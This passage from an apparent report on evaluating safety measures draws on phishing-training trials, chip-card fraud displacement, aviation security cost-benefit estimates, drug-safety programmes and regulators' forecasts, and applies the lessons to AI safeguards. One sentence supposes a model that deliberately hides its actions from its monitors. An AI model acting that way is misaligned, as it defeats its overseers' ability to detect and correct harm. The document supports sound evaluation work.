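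Researchers can detect this by looking at an outcome that the control shouldn't affect. The review cites a study of ransomware victims in which 69 per cent of organisations with MFA paid the ransom, compared with 81 per cent of those without. MFA doesn't obviously affect whether a company can restore its files after an attack, so the gap is probably because organisations with MFA are better run. Selection can also make a good control look bad. Financial firms invest in the best controls and still suffer many incidents, because criminals target them more.

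If a comparison of organisations ignores their size, it may mostly measure differences in size. In a study of web hosting companies, the number of addresses and domains they managed explained 71 per cent of the variation in abuse of their networks. Adding dozens of security indicators explained only another 3 per cent.

The review ranks hardening first and fast installation of security updates second. Both ranked near the top in several studies that used different data, and the studies' sponsors sell neither, so commercial bias is less of a concern than with Microsoft's and Google's figures. But none of the 18 studies was a randomised trial. The review also concludes that how well an organisation runs a control seems to matter more than whether it has one.

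### The phishing-training trial

Security training is one control that researchers have tested in a randomised experiment. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, studied 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre, over eight months. The centre randomly assigned them to five groups and sent everyone one fake phishing email a month. Employees who clicked the link saw one of four kinds of training page, or an error message if they were in the control group.

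The control group's click rate averaged 13.8 per cent across the ten emails, and the trained groups' rate was 1.7 percentage points lower. After adjusting for the email and other factors, the researchers estimated that trained employees had 9.5 per cent lower odds of clicking, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 5 to 14 per cent. The training therefore probably reduced clicking, but only slightly. If employees decide independently, a criminal who emails 20 of them has a 95 per cent chance of at least one click without the training and a 92 per cent chance with it.

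The trial also shows why a control group is necessary. Fewer than 2 per cent of recipients clicked on a message about their login account, while 31 per cent clicked on one about vacation policy. A company that sent the vacation email before training and the login email after it would see clicks fall by 94 per cent, and might credit the training for a drop caused by the change of email.

Low engagement probably explains part of the weak result. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24 per cent of them. Ho and colleagues kept employees in the comparison even if they closed the page immediately. This is the right way to estimate effectiveness in practice, because any real programme will have such employees too.

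Comparing employees who finished the training with those who didn't brings back the selection problem. Employees who had completed an interactive session had 19 per cent lower odds of clicking again than those who had been offered one but hadn't finished it. They may have learned something or been more conscientious to begin with. Ho and colleagues think learning is the more likely explanation, because employees who completed a plain web page showed no such improvement. But each additional plain page an employee completed was associated with 18.5 per cent higher odds of clicking. Since only people who clicked saw any training, those who completed several pages had repeatedly fallen for the emails.

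In Marsh's data, companies with security training were 43 per cent less likely to make a claim. Most of that difference probably reflects the kind of company that trains its staff, because training that barely changes what employees click on seems unlikely to nearly halve a company's claims. The comparison is imperfect, since claims and clicks are different outcomes and Marsh's category may include better courses.

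### Payment cards and displacement

Payment-card fraud is a useful example of displacement because banks record where the money goes. A thief can intercept the data on a card's magnetic stripe and copy it onto a blank card. Chips make this much harder, and the US card industry began moving to them in earnest in 2015. Counterfeit cards accounted for 44 per cent of American card fraud that year, and purchases made without the card, such as online orders, accounted for 39 per cent, according to Digital Transactions' *Counterfeiting’s Reign As the King of U.S. Payment Fraud*.

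Visa reported that counterfeit fraud dropped by 70 per cent between December 2015 and September 2017 as shops upgraded, though SecurityWeek adds that fraudsters turned to other kinds of fraud. The Kansas City Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, reports that fraud that didn't require the physical card also rose significantly in many other countries in the 2000s, immediately after they introduced chips. These before-and-after comparisons have no control group, but the repeated pattern makes coincidence less likely.

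Longer-term American data are less favorable to chips than Visa's figure. *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States After the Migration* (Hayashi, 2025) finds no fall in the rate of counterfeit fraud on debit cards processed by networks such as Visa and Mastercard. Her update, *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates* (2026), shows a small decline from 2021 to 2023, to 8 cents per $100 spent in person. On the smaller debit networks, the rate fell until 2021 and then rose. Visa's and Hayashi's findings could both be right, because Visa gave a percentage fall in counterfeit fraud over less than two years, whereas Hayashi measures the value of debit-card fraud as a share of spending over a longer period.

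According to Kansas City Fed figures, chips handled nearly 90 per cent of in-person credit-card and ordinary debit-card transactions in 2022, up from less than 5 per cent in 2015. But American cards kept the magnetic stripe, and the Atlanta Fed's *Counterfeit Cards Persist* (2025) discusses the stripe as a possible cause of continuing counterfeit fraud. If thieves concentrate on the transactions that still use the stripe, a control that covers 90 per cent of transactions may cover far less of the fraud.

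To find the net effect of a measure, an estimator has to subtract only the harm that the measure moved elsewhere:

displaced share = (harm elsewhere with the measure − harm elsewhere without it) ÷ gross reduction

net reduction = gross reduction × (1 − displaced share)

Suppose a country has $100 million of card fraud a year, of which $44 million involves counterfeit cards and $39 million involves purchases made without the physical card. Chips cut counterfeiting by 70 per cent, or $31 million. Over the same period, fraud on purchases without the card rises by $21 million, to $60 million. Online shopping was growing anyway, so suppose this fraud would have reached $50 million without chips. Then chips displaced $10 million of fraud, about a third of what they blocked, and the net reduction is $21 million. Subtracting the whole rise would have put the net reduction at $10 million.

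The estimates of $31 million, $21 million and $10 million are based on the same fraud records but different assumptions about the $50 million, which nobody can observe. An estimator could approximate that figure from countries that hadn't yet introduced chips, provided online shopping grew at a similar rate there.

### Cockpit doors and air marshals

Hijackings like those of 11 September 2001 are too rare for any of these methods. Mark Stewart, an engineer, and John Mueller, a political scientist, have nevertheless estimated how much various measures reduce the risk of another one. Their approach, which they call "back-of-the-envelope" in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, needs only the likelihood of a successful attack, the losses it would cause, the measure's cost and the share of risk it removes.

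The last of these is the hardest to find. In an early report, *Assessing the Risks, Costs and Benefits of United States Aviation Security Measures*, Stewart and Mueller assumed that the security introduced after 2001 could remove the entire risk. They credited half of this reduction to measures before boarding, such as intelligence and screening. They credited 16.67 per cent each to resistance by passengers and crew, reinforced cockpit doors, and air marshals (armed officers who travel among the passengers). Because marshals are on at most about one flight in ten, Stewart and Mueller then cut the marshals' share to 1.67 per cent.

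The estimates assume that such attacks would kill an average of 300 people a year without the new security. Cockpit doors would save 50 lives a year for $40 million, or $800,000 per life. Air marshals would save five lives a year for $900 million, or $180 million per life. US regulators typically accept costs of up to $1 million to $10 million per life saved.

The equal split has no data behind it, and Stewart and Mueller themselves thought that passengers might deserve much more of the credit. In *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security* (2013), they instead gave each layer its own chance of stopping a hijacking: 10 per cent for each of eleven layers before boarding, 5 per cent for passengers, 10 per cent for the crew, 1 per cent for other police officers on board, and 75 per cent for the doors. If the layers fail independently, the chance that a hijacker gets past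 them all is

0.9¹¹ × 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.25 = 6.6%

If marshals flew on one flight in ten and stopped every hijacking on those flights, they would lower this figure by about 0.7 percentage points, to 6.0 per cent. By the same method, a second barrier that protects the cockpit while its door is open would lower it by 5 percentage points and cost $13.5 million a year.

The 0.7 points are a share of all attempts, including those that other layers would stop anyway. Marshals stop 10 per cent of the attempts that would otherwise succeed. An analyst who multiplied 0.7 per cent by the probability of a successful attack with every other layer in place would therefore undervalue the marshals by a factor of 15. Stewart and Mueller define the attack probability as the chance of a successful attack without the measure in question, which a reader could easily take to mean the chance with every other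 layer in place.

Stewart and Mueller acknowledge that their numbers are subjective and that the layers may not be independent. For example, better screening would leave hijackers with fewer guns and make an air marshal's job easier. Some layers can also help the attacker. A hijacker who gets into the cockpit while the door is open can lock it behind him, and passengers may hesitate to fight back if they expect a marshal to act.

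Other risk analysts object more fundamentally that fixed probabilities don't suit an intelligent opponent who looks for the weakest layer. Stewart and Mueller reply that many terrorists are poor planners who adapt badly. Even if that is true of most terrorists, those who plan well may account for most of the risk. The 2001 attackers did enormous damage by exploiting crews' habit of cooperating with hijackers.

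Their case against marshals depends less on the guesses than it first appears. Marshals are on only one flight in ten, so even if they stopped every hijacking on those flights and no other measure worked, they would cost $30 million per life saved. Deterrence could change this, since the possibility of a marshal might discourage hijackers on every flight. The US Government Accountability Office, or GAO (2017), found that the agency in charge of the marshals had no information on how well they, or any of its other measures, deter attacks. Marshals have made dozens of arrests, none related to terrorism, but we would expect this record whether they deter every hijacker or there are no hijackers to deter.

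According to Reason, RAND, a research institute, judged in a 2012 study that marshals might be effective, partly as a deterrent, but did not call them cost-effective because that depends on the number of attacks, which is unknown. The method in *Benefit Cost Analysis for Counter Terrorism*, from CREATE, a research centre at the University of Southern California, at least makes that unknown explicit by estimating separately how a measure changes the likelihood of an attempted attack, the chance that the attack succeeds and the damage it does.

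### What carries over to AI

Common misuse of AI, such as writing scam emails, happens often enough for AI developers to collect evidence of the same quality. A developer could switch on a new filter for randomly chosen users and compare how often users with and without it obtain harmful answers. A blocked user might open another account, so the developer should randomise groups of linked accounts instead of single ones. Measuring displacement also requires cooperation from other companies, because only they can see whether blocked users move to their chatbots. Perhaps nobody can see who downloads a model and runs it privately.

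Such data can mislead estimates of the risk of rare catastrophes if the estimator averages over all attackers. Suppose a filter performs like Google's login checks, stopping all automated attempts and 76 per cent of targeted ones, and that one attempt in a hundred is targeted. The filter stops 99.8 per cent of all attempts. But if only the targeted attackers are capable of causing a catastrophe, it reduces that risk by at most 76 per cent.

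Tests on randomly chosen attacks have the same weakness. The 2024 review describes a study of Cyber Essentials, a British scheme of basic security controls, in which researchers sampled 200 known software flaws. The controls fully or partly dealt with 98.5 per cent of the 137 flaws that affected four imaginary companies. They would probably protect real companies less well, because attackers choose which flaws to exploit and companies are slow to install updates. A developer that tests a filter on a random sample of harmful requests should expect a similar gap between test results and performance in use.

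When even skilled attacks are too rare to count, an estimator is in much the same position as Stewart and Mueller. They published every assumed probability and varied it, which is worth copying. Their attention to coverage is also worth copying, because people can often measure coverage even when they can't measure effectiveness.

Security records are a poor guide to accidents, such as an AI agent deleting a company's files because it misread an instruction. The agent isn't looking for a way past the safeguard, so displacement should be smaller, and test results should predict real performance better than they do for security controls, as long as the tests resemble the agent's real work. Drug safety is a closer comparison, because a medicine doesn't adapt to the warning on its label, although doctors and patients may ignore the warning. But a model that deliberately hid its actions from its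 monitors would behave more like a burglar, and an estimate that assumed only accidents would be too optimistic.

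## What drug-safety measures achieved in practice

Drug regulators often require safety measures for useful but hazardous drugs before they know how well the measures will work. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require a manufacturer to run a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy, or REMS. The mildest programmes consist of a leaflet for patients, and others add letters to doctors. The strictest can require special training for doctors, certified pharmacies, laboratory tests before each prescription and a register of every patient. The FDA reserves these strict requirements for drugs it would otherwise keep off the market, according to *FDA Lacks Comprehensive Data to Determine Whether REMS Improve Drug Safety* (2013), a review by the US health department's Office of Inspector General.

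### Isotretinoin and pregnancy

Isotretinoin treats severe acne, but it can cause serious birth defects if a woman takes it while pregnant. An American programme called SMART had limited success in preventing such pregnancies, so the manufacturers replaced it with a stricter one, iPLEDGE, in 2006. *What Is the Best Approach to Reducing Birth Defects Associated with Isotretinoin?* describes iPLEDGE's rules. Everyone who distributes, prescribes, dispenses or takes the drug must register in a single database. A woman who could become pregnant needs two negative pregnancy tests before she starts and another every month. She and her doctor each enter the two forms of contraception she uses, and the entries must match.

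*Compliance with the European Pregnancy Prevention Programme in Isotretinoin Treatment* reports more than 4,600 pregnancies between 2006, when iPLEDGE began, and 2017. The rate peaked at 0.65 per cent in iPLEDGE's first year and then settled between 0.3 and 0.5 per cent. That fall does not show that iPLEDGE reduced pregnancies, because the right comparison is with what would have happened if SMART had continued.

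One study compared exposed pregnancies under SMART and iPLEDGE among women in Kaiser Permanente's Californian health plans. It covered 9,912 courses of treatment and 29 exposed pregnancies. *Isotretinoin; A review on the Utilization Pattern in Pregnancy* describes the fall under iPLEDGE as significant, whereas *Compliance with the European Pregnancy Prevention Programme* reports that comparative data show no significant reduction. The study was probably too small to settle the question. If half the courses fell under each programme and iPLEDGE had halved the risk, we would expect about 19 exposed pregnancies under SMART and 10 under iPLEDGE. If the risk were the same under both, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a halving from 3 per 1,000, the researchers would have needed about 16,000 courses under each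 programme.

Comparisons between countries don't help much. *Use of isotretinoin among girls and women of childbearing age* gives 3.3 to 6.5 exposed pregnancies per 1,000 users in the United States and 3.1 to 6.2 in Canada, where the prevention programme is voluntary. These similar rates are weak evidence that compulsion adds little, because the American figure comes from reports to the FDA, which must miss some pregnancies, and includes nine years before iPLEDGE, the compulsory American programme. The Canadian figure comes from health records. France's figure, 0.32 to 0.95, is so much lower that differences in counting may explain part of the gap.

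American doctors also prescribed less isotretinoin after iPLEDGE began, while contraceptive use among the women who took it hardly changed. A programme can reduce harm by reducing the number of users, without making treatment safer. If the number of users falls from 100,000 to 80,000 and the pregnancy rate stays at 4 per 1,000, pregnancies exposed to the drug fall from 400 to 320. Whether that is a good result depends on what happened to the 20,000 people who went without the drug.

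### Forms, tests and injuries

Exposed pregnancies are fairly close to the harm iPLEDGE is meant to prevent. Many evaluations instead use process measures, which record whether people carried out the programme's steps, such as signing a form or taking a test. An outcome measure records whether fewer people came to harm.

European regulators had trouble with this distinction when they tried to protect unborn children from valproate, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder. *The Awareness and Adherence of the Valproate Pregnancy Prevention Program* cites an international register in which 10.3 per cent of babies exposed in the womb had major malformations. In 2014 the European Medicines Agency advised doctors to give valproate to girls and women of childbearing age only if other treatments didn't work or caused intolerable side effects. *Effectiveness of risk minimisation measures for valproate*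 (Toussi, Shlaen and colleagues, 2020) compared how often women in five countries had tried another drug before starting valproate, before and after this advice. Several of the researchers worked for companies that sell valproate.

*Latest clinical recommendations on valproate use for migraine prophylaxis in women* reports early data suggesting that prescribing had changed. But a woman who takes valproate after trying another drug exposes a pregnancy just as much as one who starts with it. According to *Secular Trends in the Use of Valproate‐Containing Medicines in Women*, the agency's 2018 review found that many patients were still poorly informed, and many women of childbearing age were still taking the drug. Regulators then banned its use for migraine and bipolar disorder during pregnancy. The number of exposed pregnancies would have been a better measure from the start, because researchers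 already knew roughly how much harm each exposure does. AI developers seldom have such an estimate. A company can count the requests its filter blocks, but it has little idea how many would have led to harm.

The American programme for clozapine shows how far process measures can mislead. Clozapine is the only drug the FDA has approved for schizophrenia that doesn't respond to other treatments. It can also cause severe neutropenia, a steep drop in certain white blood cells that leaves patients open to fatal infections. Soon after clozapine was launched in Finland in 1975, 17 patients developed the condition and eight died. American doctors have therefore had to order regular blood tests since the drug was approved in 1989, so that they can stop treatment in time.

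The tests themselves seem to work. The FDA's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) for Clozapine Products* (2024) reports that about 35 per cent of known cases worldwide were fatal before testing became widespread, compared with 3 per cent under weekly testing in 1997. Part of this fall may have occurred because weekly tests also find cases that would have been missed, which lowers the share of fatal cases without saving anyone, but that seems unlikely to explain a drop this large.

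The REMS supplemented the tests by requiring doctors to report the results and pharmacists to check them before handing over the drug, so its effect depended on how many extra tests it caused. Suppose testing prevents 80 per cent of deaths among the patients who get it. If doctors would test 80 per cent of patients anyway and the REMS raises that to 90 per cent, the risk of death falls from 36 to 28 per cent of what it would be without testing. The REMS itself then reduces deaths by 22 per cent, but an estimate that credited it with the full effect of testing would put the reduction at 72 per cent.

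To learn how much testing took place, the FDA could compare the forms that doctors submitted with insurance claims for blood tests.

| Measure of testing | Result |
|---|---|
| Patients whose doctor ticked "yes" to monitoring as recommended | about 96% |
| Courses of treatment with a blood test in the 30 days before the start | 63–69% |
| Courses with no gap of more than 33 days between tests in the first six months | 36–41% |
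| Courses with no gap of more than 10 days in the first six months, when tests are due weekly | 7–10% |

The true compliance rate probably lies between the first row and the last. The forms overstate compliance because doctors in the programme had a reason to tick "yes", and in a typical month a quarter to a third of patients got the drug outside the programme. The insurance data understate it because they can miss tests that a hospital includes in a single bill, and because one late test excludes a patient from the last row. A company that saw only the forms would have thought that nearly everyone was following the rules.

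Doctors submitted more than 2.8 million of these forms over about two and a half years, but they contained almost no information about injuries. They flagged neutropenia-related problems in 319 patients in one reporting period and 390 in the next, but the programme had outcomes for only seven of these patients. After a new version of the form appeared in November 2021, the number of patients with apparent severe neutropenia rose from 176 to 5,467. Many of these were typing errors. The form asked for cells per microlitre, and some people entered a healthy count of 8,000 as 8. The FDA concluded that it did not know what effect the REMS had on testing.

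AI companies could make the same mistake with records of completed audits, staff training or signed risk assessments. These records can show that a measure failed, since an audit that never took place can't have prevented anything, but they are much weaker evidence that a measure worked.

### Harm from withheld benefit

A safety measure can also do harm by keeping people away from something that would have helped them. A long dispute over antidepressants centres on this possibility. In October 2004 the FDA announced a boxed warning, its strongest kind, about suicidal thoughts and behaviour in young people who take the drugs. The evidence came from short trials in which suicidal thoughts or behaviour were 1.95 times as common on the drugs as on placebo (95 per cent confidence interval 1.28 to 2.98), according to *Antidepressant Prescribing and Suicide/Self-Harm by Young Australians*. In 2007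 the FDA extended the warning to adults under 25.

Critics believe the FDA's black-box warning on antidepressants frightened doctors and patients away from treatment and so may have led to more suicides. *The FDA “Black Box” Warning on Antidepressant Suicide Risk in Young Adults* points to a decline in prescriptions alongside a rise in suicidal events among people with severe depression, and describes two patients who refused the drugs. The best-known study supporting this view, by Gibbons and colleagues, linked a 22 per cent fall in prescriptions to a rise in youth suicides.

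*Duty to Warn* (Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry, 2020) rejects this argument and defends the warning. The critics' case relies on totals for whole populations, which is a central weakness. If prescriptions fall and suicides rise in the same year, we still don't know whether the young people who died were the ones who went without treatment, or whether something else changed. The evidence for the side effect is stronger because it comes from randomised trials, but those trials were too short and small to measure deaths, and they couldn't show how doctors would respond to a warning. So the harm from lost treatment is unproven, but it hasn't been ruled out.

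Suppose 100,000 people take a drug that seriously injures one user in 1,000 and prevents equally serious injuries in three in 1,000. A warning leads 20,000 people to stop taking it, and doctors monitor the other 80,000 more closely, which halves their side effects.

| | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries from side effects | 100 | 40 |
| Injuries that the drug prevents | 300 | 240 |
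| Net injuries prevented | 200 | 200 |

Counting only side effects would show a 60 per cent reduction, although the warning leaves people no better off overall. If the people who stopped taking the drug had found an equally effective treatment, the warning would have been a clear success.

One of the FDA's main reasons for ending the clozapine REMS was that it kept the drug from patients who could benefit. By FDA estimates, between 814,000 and 1.2 million Americans have treatment-resistant schizophrenia, but fewer than 148,000 people received clozapine from outpatient pharmacies in 2023. The REMS was only one cause of this low use, since many doctors also worry about the drug's other side effects or have little experience with it. In a survey of 196 doctors who prescribed clozapine, 60 per cent reported frequent delays because of the required blood tests, yet about two-thirds thought the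 positives of the testing requirements outweighed the negatives. The survey left out doctors who avoided clozapine altogether, who may have had the strongest objections.

A small loss of access can outweigh the prevention of a rare side effect. Suppose the programme prevents five deaths from neutropenia among 10,000 patients, and its paperwork keeps another 1,000 people from getting clozapine. The programme saves lives on balance only if the drug would have prevented fewer than five deaths among those 1,000. About 5 per cent of people with schizophrenia, or 50 in 1,000, die by suicide, so clozapine would only have to prevent a tenth of those suicides to cancel the programme's benefit.

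The FDA had recognised the problem years earlier and chosen not to enforce the REMS fully. FDA (2024) withdrew its earlier claim that full enforcement could have withheld or delayed treatment for more than 45,000 patients a year, and reported instead that exceptions to the rules had given 64,208 patients access to clozapine. Outside advisers then voted, 14 to 1 in each case, that the reporting and checking of test results and the compulsory education were unnecessary for safe use. The FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Drug Safety and Risk Management Advisory Committee* (2024) records their view that the requirements obstructed access without adding much safety.

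The programme ended on 13 June 2025. The risk of neutropenia remains, as FDA (2025) acknowledges, and doctors should continue the blood tests. But doctors know far more about the danger than they did in 1989, and the agency judged that the label and a new leaflet for patients were enough. It also expected access to improve. The decision seems reasonable, but the studies the FDA relied on don't show what would happen without a programme restricting who could get the drug. Deaths were rare in those studies, with two among 6,488 veterans who started clozapine between 1999 and 2023, but some such programme was in place throughout, at least on paper. The REMS began in 2015, when it replaced six older programmes with similar restrictions.

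The first results on access are hard to interpret. *Impact of 2025 REMS discontinuation on clozapine prescribing* (Preusch, Hill and colleagues, 2026) covers the records of 201,335 adults with schizophrenia or a related disorder. After the FDA stopped expecting people to take part in clozapine's safety programme (the REMS), new prescriptions rose from an average of 9.86 to 14.99 per 10,000 patients a month. The average number of new prescriptions actually fell, from 154 to 140 a month, and the rate rose only because the database had about a third fewer patients who could have started clozapine. If the patients who disappeared from the data were less likely to need the drug, the rate would have risen even if doctors had prescribed as before. The study had no comparison group and didn't measure blood tests, infections or deaths.

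An AI measure might harm vaccine researchers whose questions a biology filter refuses, or hospitals that wait longer for a better diagnostic model. An estimate should include these harms even when they are harder to count than the misuse the measure prevents.

### Planning the evaluation before launch

Few American drug-safety programmes had evidence that they worked. The HHS Office of Inspector General looked at 49 programmes for which the FDA had reviewed the manufacturer's assessment. The FDA had found that seven met all their goals and 21 did not. It couldn't tell whether another 17 had, and it gave no verdict on the other four. Only one of the 19 strictest programmes met all its goals. Even a programme that met its goals hadn't necessarily prevented injuries, because many goals concerned what doctors and patients knew about the risk.

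Missing data caused much of the trouble. Nearly half of the manufacturers' assessments lacked information the FDA had asked for, and the agency could not punish them for omitting it. Some surveys were too small, but the FDA hadn't told manufacturers how many people to ask. Three assessments were due before the programmes had run long enough to judge.

A later review by the HHS Office of Inspector General found that the FDA lacked figures from before two opioid painkiller programmes began and couldn't separate their effects from those of other efforts against opioid abuse. The programme for long-acting opioids was supposed to reduce serious harm from misuse. In 2018, after years of poor data, the FDA changed the programme's goals and began to measure how many prescribers completed voluntary training, which is easier to count but doesn't show whether the programme reduced harm.

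Most of these problems are much easier to prevent before launch than to repair afterwards. Suppose an AI developer plans to require identity checks for detailed questions about viruses. For three months beforehand, it could record how many accounts obtain dangerous answers and how many legitimate researchers get the help they need. It could then introduce the checks for randomly chosen groups of accounts, as the medical centre did with its phishing training, while still counting both. A calculation like the one for isotretinoin would show how many accounts the trial needs. The developer should also decide in advance what result would make it drop the checks, since a measure that nobody has to justify can last for decades. A regulator that requires such checks needs the power to demand these data from the developer.

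### How AI differs from medicines

A drug has a defined dose and a defined group of patients, and it goes through trials before approval. When clozapine reached the American market, its manufacturer had already seen 15 cases of severe neutropenia among 1,743 patients, so the FDA had a baseline risk to work from. An AI model has no standard dose, and the same model may write a school essay for one user and help another search for software flaws. A trial of the first use would reveal little about the second.

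Clozapine has been the same molecule since the 1970s, and the FDA could draw on about 20 years of data when it reconsidered the REMS. AI developers now replace their leading models within months. By the time researchers finish evaluating a safeguard, the model it protected may be out of use, and the next model may be more dangerous or harder to control.

Patients usually bear the risks of a drug, so they have a strong reason to follow the safety rules. Someone who wants to misuse an AI model has the opposite incentive. Evidence from drug programmes may therefore overstate how well AI measures work when they rely on users to tell the truth, such as a form that asks for the purpose of a request. It is less informative about automatic filters, which check every request whether or not anyone cooperates. It is probably most relevant to measures that busy, mostly well-meaning professionals carry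 out, such as incident reporting, staff training and reviews before release. The clozapine forms are a good reason to check what these professionals do and not only what they report.

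## How regulators' forecasts compared with results

A record of what a measure achieved is more useful to an estimator if someone wrote down a forecast beforehand. Since 1981, presidential orders have required US agencies to estimate the costs and benefits of major new rules in a document called a regulatory impact assessment. These assessments are probably the largest collection of written predictions about how well safety measures will work. Researchers call estimates made before a rule takes effect "ex ante" and compare them with "ex post" estimates made afterwards.

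Regulators' forecasts are rarely compared with results. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had reviewed more than 1,100 major rules by the time it published its *2005 Report to Congress on the Costs and Benefits of Federal Regulations*. Of these, 190 had especially large effects on businesses or local governments, and as far as OMB knew, nobody had checked the forecasts for most of them.

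### What an impact assessment calculates

An assessment needs a baseline (what would happen without the rule), a prediction of how many people or firms will comply, a prediction of how much harm their compliance will prevent, and a value in dollars for that harm. Aiken and Brumbaugh, in *Assessing Risk, Effectiveness, and Benefits in Transportation Regulation*, give the formula that the US road-safety agency uses:

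benefits = target population × effectiveness × value

The target population is the number of deaths and injuries that the rule could affect. Suppose 1,000 people a year die in one type of crash, and a safety device would prevent 30 per cent of these deaths. A first estimate would be that requiring the device saves 300 lives a year, and this number shrinks as the assumptions become more realistic.

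| Assumption added | Deaths the rule prevents per year |
|---|---|
| No car has the device yet | 300 |
| Half of cars already have it | 176 |
| Without the rule, 80% of cars would soon have it anyway | 71 |
| With the rule, only 95% of cars have a working device | 53 |

The second row accounts for half the cars having the device when the 1,000 deaths happened. With no devices, the number of deaths would have been 1,000 ÷ (1 − 0.5 × 0.3), or 1,176.

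US agencies price the 53 lives using the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people would pay for a small reduction in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their risk of death by 1 in 100,000, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. At that value, the rule's benefit is about $530 million a year.

Effectiveness is usually the hardest number to estimate. Engineers can test car equipment by crashing vehicles with dummies inside, but estimates for other rules depend on judgement. In 2015 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required airlines to adopt formal procedures for finding and fixing hazards. Its experts read the reports on 123 accidents that involved human error and judged how likely the procedures would have been to prevent each one. For most accidents, they put the likelihood at 20 per cent.

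Agencies also have to avoid crediting two rules with preventing the same accident. The US railroad regulator estimated that measures against fatigue would prevent 67 per cent of the relevant accidents. It expected automatic train control to prevent 80 per cent of them anyway, so it credited the fatigue rule with 67 per cent of the remaining 20 per cent, or about 13 per cent of the total.

The FAA used the 2009 crash of Colgan Air Flight 3407 in its forecasts for four rules, and assigned them probabilities of 50, 20, 20 and 5 per cent of preventing it. The agency keeps the total for any one crash at or below 100 per cent so that it doesn't count the crash more than once. But adding the probabilities is only correct if no two rules would have prevented the crash in the same circumstances. If the rules worked independently, the four together would have had a 70 per cent chance of preventing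 it, rather than the 95 per cent found by adding.

Aiken and Brumbaugh note that starting from past deaths doesn't work for new technologies, which have no accident record. An estimator assessing a rule on AI-assisted bioterrorism has to guess both the target population and the rule's effectiveness, so the forecast is likely to be less accurate than one for a car part.

### Three reviews of the forecasts

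The best-known comparison, *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000), covers 28 rules, most of them American environmental or workplace rules. Regulators overestimated the total cost of 14 and underestimated the total cost of three. But the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the workplace safety agency, OSHA, overestimated the cost per unit of pollution or risk removed only about as often as they underestimated it. Total costs were often lower than forecast because the rules achieved less than the agencies predicted, so the agencies probably overestimated the benefits too.

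Suppose an agency expects 100 factories to each fit a $1 million filter, and only 60 do. The rule costs $60 million instead of $100 million, but removes only 60 per cent of the expected pollution.

Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), a working paper of the same title, covers 25 rules. Regulators overestimated the reduction in pollution or exposure for nine rules, underestimated it for four, and were about right for ten. They overestimated total cost for 12 rules and underestimated it for two. The paper's abstract gives this last figure as six, but that is the number of underestimates for cost per unit.

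In 2005 OMB compiled a larger set of 47 rules, 15 of which were also in the earlier study. Agencies had overestimated the benefits of 19 rules, underestimated the benefits of two, and been accurate, meaning within 25 per cent, for 18. But 12 of those 18 were pesticide bans, whose estimates OMB counted as accurate by definition because a ban removes all of the banned use.

Resources for the Future, the research institute where Harrington and his colleagues worked, later commissioned nine new case studies for its Regulatory Performance Initiative. The researchers made 18 comparisons between the forecast and actual benefits or effectiveness of federal rules. Ten forecasts were too high, six were too low, and two were within about 25 per cent of the result. Including a state-run, federally funded loan programme for sewage works raises the number of accurate forecasts from two to six.

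| Comparisons of benefits or effectiveness | Too high | About right | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrington and colleagues, 1999 | 9 | 10 | 4 |
| OMB, 2005 | 19 | 18 | 2 |
| OMB, without the 12 pesticide bans | 19 | 6 | 2 |
| Regulatory Performance Initiative, federal rules | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| The same, with the state-run programme | 10 | 6 | 6 |

Overestimates outnumber underestimates in all five rows and accurate forecasts in four, but by how much depends on which cases one includes. For example, the four accurate state forecasts concern one loan programme in four states, so they are closer to one success than to four. The summary of the Regulatory Performance Initiative warns against drawing statistical inferences from so few cases with such different methods. The warning applies even more to pooling the reviews, because some rules appear in more than one.

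The "results" in these comparisons are also estimates, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the rule.

### Pulp mills, eggs and acid rain

A regulator's forecasts for a single rule can be accurate for some effects and inaccurate for others. The EPA's rule for pulp and paper mills covered several pollutants. Two economists, Gray and Shadbegian, compared mills that had to follow the rule with mills that didn't. Releases of chloroform fell almost exactly as much as the EPA had predicted. Releases of benzene and other volatile organic compounds fell by about half the predicted amount, and some of these reductions could have been due to chance. The EPA had also predicted a fall in particulates (fine particles in the air), but the economists found no significant reduction. Multiplying every forecast for this rule by the same correction factor would have made at least one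 of them worse. Forecasts for AI audits could, for example, be similarly right about cyberattacks but far too optimistic about biological weapons.

A rule on egg safety may have achieved even less. The FDA required egg farmers to take steps against *Salmonella* Enteritidis, a type of bacteria that people catch mainly from eggs. Another economist, Lutter, compared illnesses from this type with illnesses from *Salmonella* types that are common in poultry but not in eggs, before and after the rule. If illnesses from the egg type fell from 100 to 80 while the others fell from 100 to 85, he would estimate that the rule prevented only five illnesses, because illnesses from the egg type would probably have fallen by 15 without it. Using real data, Lutter couldn't rule out that the rule had no effect, though it may have had one too small for him to detect.

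An accurate forecast of total sulphur dioxide emissions under the acid rain programme could still have missed a change in the health damage they caused. The programme limited total emissions from power stations and let their owners trade permits. Chan and three colleagues estimated that the health damage in 2002 was several billion dollars higher than it would have been if every power station had emitted only its own allocation. Trading had moved emissions from the thinly populated west to the more crowded east.

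### Brake lights, air bags and stability control

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, checks its own forecasts more often than most regulators. Its rule requiring a third brake light in the middle of a car's rear is a good test case because NHTSA based the forecast on large trials. *Validation of the Reduction of Rear-End Collisions by a High-Mounted Auxiliary Stoplamp* (1981) describes one in which a telephone company ran 5,400 cars for a year, half of them with the extra light. The cars with the light had 53 per cent fewer rear-end collisions in which the driver in front was braking. Two trials with taxis gave similar results. Since about a third of rear-end collisions don't involve braking, NHTSA predicted a 33 per cent reduction in rear-end collisions overall.

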